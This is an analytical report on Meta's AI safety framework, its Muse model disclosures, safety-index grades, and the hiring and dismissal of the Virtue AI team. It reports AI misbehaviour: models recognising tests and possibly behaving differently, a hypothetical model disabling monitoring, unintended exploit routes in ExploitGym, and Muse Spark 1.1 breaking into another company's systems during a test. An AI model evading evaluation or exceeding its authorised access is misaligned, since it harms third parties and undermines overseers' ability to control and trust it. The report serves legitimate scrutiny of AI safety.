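| Published test results | Almost no detail for Llama 4 | Separate reports on several Muse models |
| Access to the best model | Anyone can download the weights | Customers use it through Meta's services |
| Overall safety grade | D (1.06) in July 2025 | D+ (1.32) in July 2026 |

The main addition in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is **loss of control**, meaning that people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The first framework covered only harm people might do with a model.

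Meta now looks for two failures that could lead to loss of control. It could lose the ability to judge a model's safety before release, for example because the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them. It could also lose the ability to monitor a model in use, for example because the model disables the monitoring software.

Meta also changed how it measures the help a model gives to criminals. In its first framework, Meta compared the model with existing tools, including other companies' AI. In the new scenarios for hacking and fraud, it compares what criminals could do with the model to what they could do without any frontier AI. For these crimes, Meta can no longer discount the help its model gives because a competitor's model already gives the same help.

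However, Meta weakened its promise to stop development. The framework's heading for the critical level is now "Develop with Mitigations", and Meta can continue once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. The change may make little practical difference, since work on the model still has to wait for the safeguards, but Meta itself decides whether they are good enough. The experts who graded Meta for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) counted the change as backsliding.

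They said the same of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Meta and these three companies were competing fiercely for researchers. If researchers had rewarded firm promises, at least one of the four should have seen an advantage in keeping its promise.

### What Meta published about the Muse models

Meta disclosed far more about the Muse models than about Llama 4. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes tests for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and explains why Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable. Meta published another report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a version in which several AI agents work on a problem together.

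The later reports are more informative because the models were more dangerous. Meta (2026) disclosed in July that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the high risk level, though not for loss of control, before Meta added safeguards. Meta released the model after concluding that the safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower.

In October Meta launched Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. According to Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d'IA « frontier »*, Meta could not rule out that Muse Wonder Full would pose a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. Meta gave the model extra safety training and added classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests or answers.

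Meta also reported an awkward result from ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a "flag". Muse Wonder Full retrieved 92 flags, but Meta found that it had used the weakness the test's designers expected in only 21 cases. In the rest it had found another way in, which the total alone would not show.

Meta can publish its full reports after it releases the models, though, which is too late for outsiders to use them to object before release. Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet* describes the report on Muse Spark as still to come, and Meta promises a full report "soon" in *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026). In its framework, Meta commits only to publishing "in a timely manner".

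### Outside testers

Meta let some outsiders test its models. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that Muse Spark often recognised when it was being tested, according to Social9's *Meta Launches Muse Spark*. Meta's new section on loss of control lists this ability as a warning sign, because a model that can spot a test may behave differently after release.

Testers also used PropensityBench, a benchmark from the University of Maryland. Most safety tests measure what a model can do, but this one gives a model simulated access to dangerous tools and measures how often it uses them. For instance, the model might be able to override an industrial safety warning (University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*).

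The institute's experts agreed that Meta was doing more testing, internally and with outsiders, but noted that it had left out tests of whether a model can manipulate people. They recommended that Meta set up audits of its framework. Meta also pays people who find flaws in its systems, and these rewards now cover flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe.

Meta's testing got worse in one respect. It had run trials with human volunteers for Llama 3.1, but in 2026 the institute found no such trials for any of the nine companies' flagship models. Few competitors had ever run them, and none was pressing Meta to resume them.

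### Fewer downloads of the best models

Meta no longer publishes the weights of its best model. It sells access to Muse Wonder through an online service for developers and a coding tool, and can cut off customers who misuse it.

A researcher who had objected to open weights would probably welcome Meta keeping Muse Wonder's weights closed, but Meta has an obvious commercial reason to do so. Clubic reports that Meta charges developers $4 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $20 per million it produces, and that subscriptions including Muse Wonder Full cost $50 or $200 a month. Few people would pay these prices if they could download the model for free.

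Meta hasn't ruled out publishing weights again, and the new framework covers open releases as well as closed ones.

### A slightly better grade

The Future of Life Institute has published two editions of its index since the summer of 2025. Meta's grades barely changed in the first, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and rose slightly in the second, published in July 2026.

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
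|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Risk assessment | D | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D | D- | D+ |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) mentions the rise in its summary of the results. But Meta would have placed fourth even with its December score of 1.10, because the two companies that had been just ahead of it, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, fell to 0.65 and 0.88.

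After the hiring began, Meta also made little progress against the companies it recruits from. It was 1.04 points behind OpenAI and 0.70 behind Google DeepMind in July 2025, and 0.96 and 0.69 points behind them a year later.

Meta's grade for current harms fell partly because the institute added two indicators to that part of the index, one on serious incidents and one on military use. An expert cited Meta's record on children's safety, including a jury finding that cost it $375 million, and incidents with sexual companion chatbots. A better framework for catastrophic risks would not have prevented these problems with Meta's products.

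Meta still has an F for existential safety, despite its new section on loss of control. The experts considered every company's efforts on this subject inadequate. The grades cover only evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, before Meta published its report on Muse Spark 1.1 or hired a team of AI security specialists.

### The Virtue AI team

Those specialists came from Virtue AI, a startup that sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems and blocking harmful behaviour while the systems are running. In June 2026 Meta hired its three founders, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other team members, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). The terms have not been made public.

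They were well qualified. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026) describes Song as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a prominent expert on AI safety. Their company had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards agency. At Meta, Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, who oversaw products and applied research when MSL began, and Koyejo was to report to Rob Fergus, the head of the older research lab FAIR.

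In an internal memo that Axios saw, Meta said it was shipping AI products "to billions of people" and building increasingly capable agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It called keeping them safe and reliable "foundational". In the parts Axios quotes, Meta justifies the hiring by the needs of its products, and Friedman's role also suggests that motive.

Meta let the team go at the start of October, just over three months later. Gold reports that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone blamed clashing work styles and said MSL remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk. The founders don't appear to have given their account publicly.

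Without the Virtue AI team's account, it's impossible to say whether the clash involved safety. The team may have wanted slower releases than Meta did, but professors and startup founders may also struggle to fit in at any large company. The team had also arrived together with its own way of working, which People Matters suggests can make integration difficult.

The episode also fits poorly with the theory that competition for staff makes companies more careful. Meta competed for safety specialists, and hiring them gave it a chance to show other researchers that it took safety seriously. It then dismissed them in the same month it released its most capable model. A company worried about its safety reputation among researchers would have had good reason to avoid this, or at least to explain it more fully.

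Meta still has other safety staff. The report on Muse Spark 1.1 lists as its authors an AI security team and a team for preparedness, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and alignment.

### Can Meta's staff press for more caution?

Researchers already at Meta could influence it by objecting internally. In the new framework, Meta says it is developing a way for employees to confidentially or anonymously report violations of the framework or serious dangers to the public. It promises to protect those who do so from retaliation.

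The reports would go to the chief AI officer, the director of alignment and risk, and an internal governance team. The chief AI officer also approves the release of models, so an employee who thought an approved model was dangerous would be complaining partly to the person who approved it. The institute's experts pointed out that the board of directors has no power over these decisions under the framework.

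They also recommended that Meta bring its culture into line with its whistleblower policy. They considered the policy reasonable but thought Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Researchers who see a former colleague punished for speaking out will be less willing to complain, regardless of the policy. If Meta had been trying to win over people who worry about safety, protecting critics would have been an easy way to do it.

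### What Meta's leaders said

In his letter on "personal superintelligence" at the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg warned of new safety concerns. This could have reassured researchers considering an offer, but he did not promise any particular test or safeguard.

By the autumn of 2026 the debate had shifted to whether companies should slow down. Zuckerberg favored letting developers choose their own pace over having outside regulation impose it, according to 전. He also said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

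A delay would be stronger evidence of change than a new policy, because holding back a finished product costs money. But Zuckerberg was arguing that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and an example of Meta's restraint helped his case. Meta also launched its Muse agent on 8 September despite flaws found in testing, according to Clubic, so whatever caused the delay, Meta didn't wait until every known problem was fixed.

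Alexandr Wang had shown an interest in catastrophic risks before he joined Meta. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They treated advanced AI as a national security issue, like nuclear weapons, and wanted governments to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists. That aim is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of a frontier model.

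### Did recruits bring better practices with them?

Hiring can change a company even if nobody refuses to join it. A researcher who has worked at OpenAI or Anthropic knows how that company tests its models, and may expect her new employer to do the same. People concerned about safety would welcome this influence, but it differs from talent-market pressure, which comes from researchers refusing Meta's offers.

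Some of Meta's new practices look similar to those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta calls its safety reports "preparedness" reports, and OpenAI calls its safety policy the Preparedness Framework. The title of Meta's new framework includes the word "scaling", as does that of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Meta also promises to publish a "model spec" describing how it wants its models to behave, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do.

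But anyone can read these companies' policies online, so Meta didn't need to recruit their staff to copy them. It would be better evidence if a former OpenAI researcher had helped write the framework, or if a recruit had described persuading Meta to adopt a test. No recruit seems to have publicly claimed this. Moreover, Meta hired the researchers named in Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo to make models more capable, and they may have known little about their old employers' safety work.

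Wang is the most plausible example. He joined during the hiring spree, had already written about catastrophic risk, and as chief AI officer is responsible for carrying out the new framework. He also supervises the director of alignment and risk and must make sure the director has enough staff and computing power. Even so, Meta would probably have needed a new framework under any chief AI officer, because the law had changed.

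### Laws that required much of what Meta did

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, three months before Meta published the new framework. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

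Meta's framework contains a version of each of these. Its wording for what employees can report, a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", is almost the same as the law's. The law also counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, which would explain why Meta added loss of control to its framework.

The institute also notes that five developers, including Meta, published or updated their frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. The five differed widely in safety reputation and hiring success. A new legal duty explains why they all acted at about the same time, whereas pressure from recruits should have most affected the companies with the worst reputations.

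The law doesn't require some of what Meta has published, such as its model spec and the details about ExploitGym. Meta may have published these to keep up with its competitors, since a developer that publishes much less than OpenAI or Anthropic invites unfavourable comparisons from journalists and customers as well as researchers.

### More dangerous models and more demanding customers

Meta attributes the changes to the growing abilities of its models. It writes in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that reliability, security and user protections matter more as AI becomes more capable and more personal. This is a convincing partial explanation, because Meta's own framework bars it from releasing a model as capable as Muse Spark 1.1 without safeguards.

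Customers also have more to lose from an agent than from a chatbot. Meta wants people to let Muse work across their messages, calendars and documents, so a mistake could expose private information. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), a long article by an MSL engineer and vice president, is meant to help readers decide how far they can trust the agent. Meta would have needed to reassure these users even if every researcher had been eager to work there.

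### A breach during testing

In August 2026, a day after launching its coding agent, Meta admitted that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta was the third major developer to disclose such an incident, after OpenAI and Anthropic (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*).

The model, Muse Spark 1.1, had internet access because an outside testing company, Irregular, had set up the test incorrectly. The model then exploited a weakness in another company's systems and made changes there, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). A month earlier, Meta had rated the model's risk of loss of control as moderate or lower.

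Politicians responded quickly. In a letter to Meta published by Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), they asked whether removing the model's usual safeguards for the test had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the model could have reached critical infrastructure. They also asked Meta to describe how its safety controls for internal models differ from those on public ones.

The April changes came before the breach, so the breach can't have caused them. It may have influenced later decisions, including the delay that Zuckerberg mentioned in September and the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which Meta cited when it launched Muse Wonder. A public embarrassment followed by questions from the Senate gives a company a more urgent reason to act than the risk of some researchers turning it down.

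### Did Meta ever connect safety with hiring?

When Meta announced the framework and the Muse models, it attributed its safety work to the needs of users and the growing power of the technology, and did not mention recruitment. The memo about Virtue AI does discuss recruitment, but the quoted passage describes new staff as a way to make products safer and does not present safety as a way to attract them. No Meta executive appears to have said publicly that the company improved its safety practice to help it hire.

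Meta's April announcement mentions neither recruitment nor the law, although the law must have mattered. A company has little to gain from admitting that it did something because it had to. But if Meta had improved its safety practice to attract researchers, it would have wanted them to know. Its recruiters could have told candidates privately, but a public announcement would have reached far more of them.

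The timing doesn't suggest a hiring motive either. Meta recruited hardest between June and August 2025, when a better framework or a detailed report on Llama 4 would have helped most in persuading people to join. It published neither and still recruited dozens of people. Meta made the changes the following April, after the California law had taken effect and when it had a new model to release.

Researchers may still have had some influence. Meta needs safety specialists to write its reports and test its models, and these specialists are more likely than other engineers to leave if their employer ignores the results. Their wishes could have affected how much Meta tested or disclosed without any public mention. If so, the pressure was not strong enough to make Meta preserve the promise to stop development, bring back the trials with human volunteers or keep the Virtue AI team.
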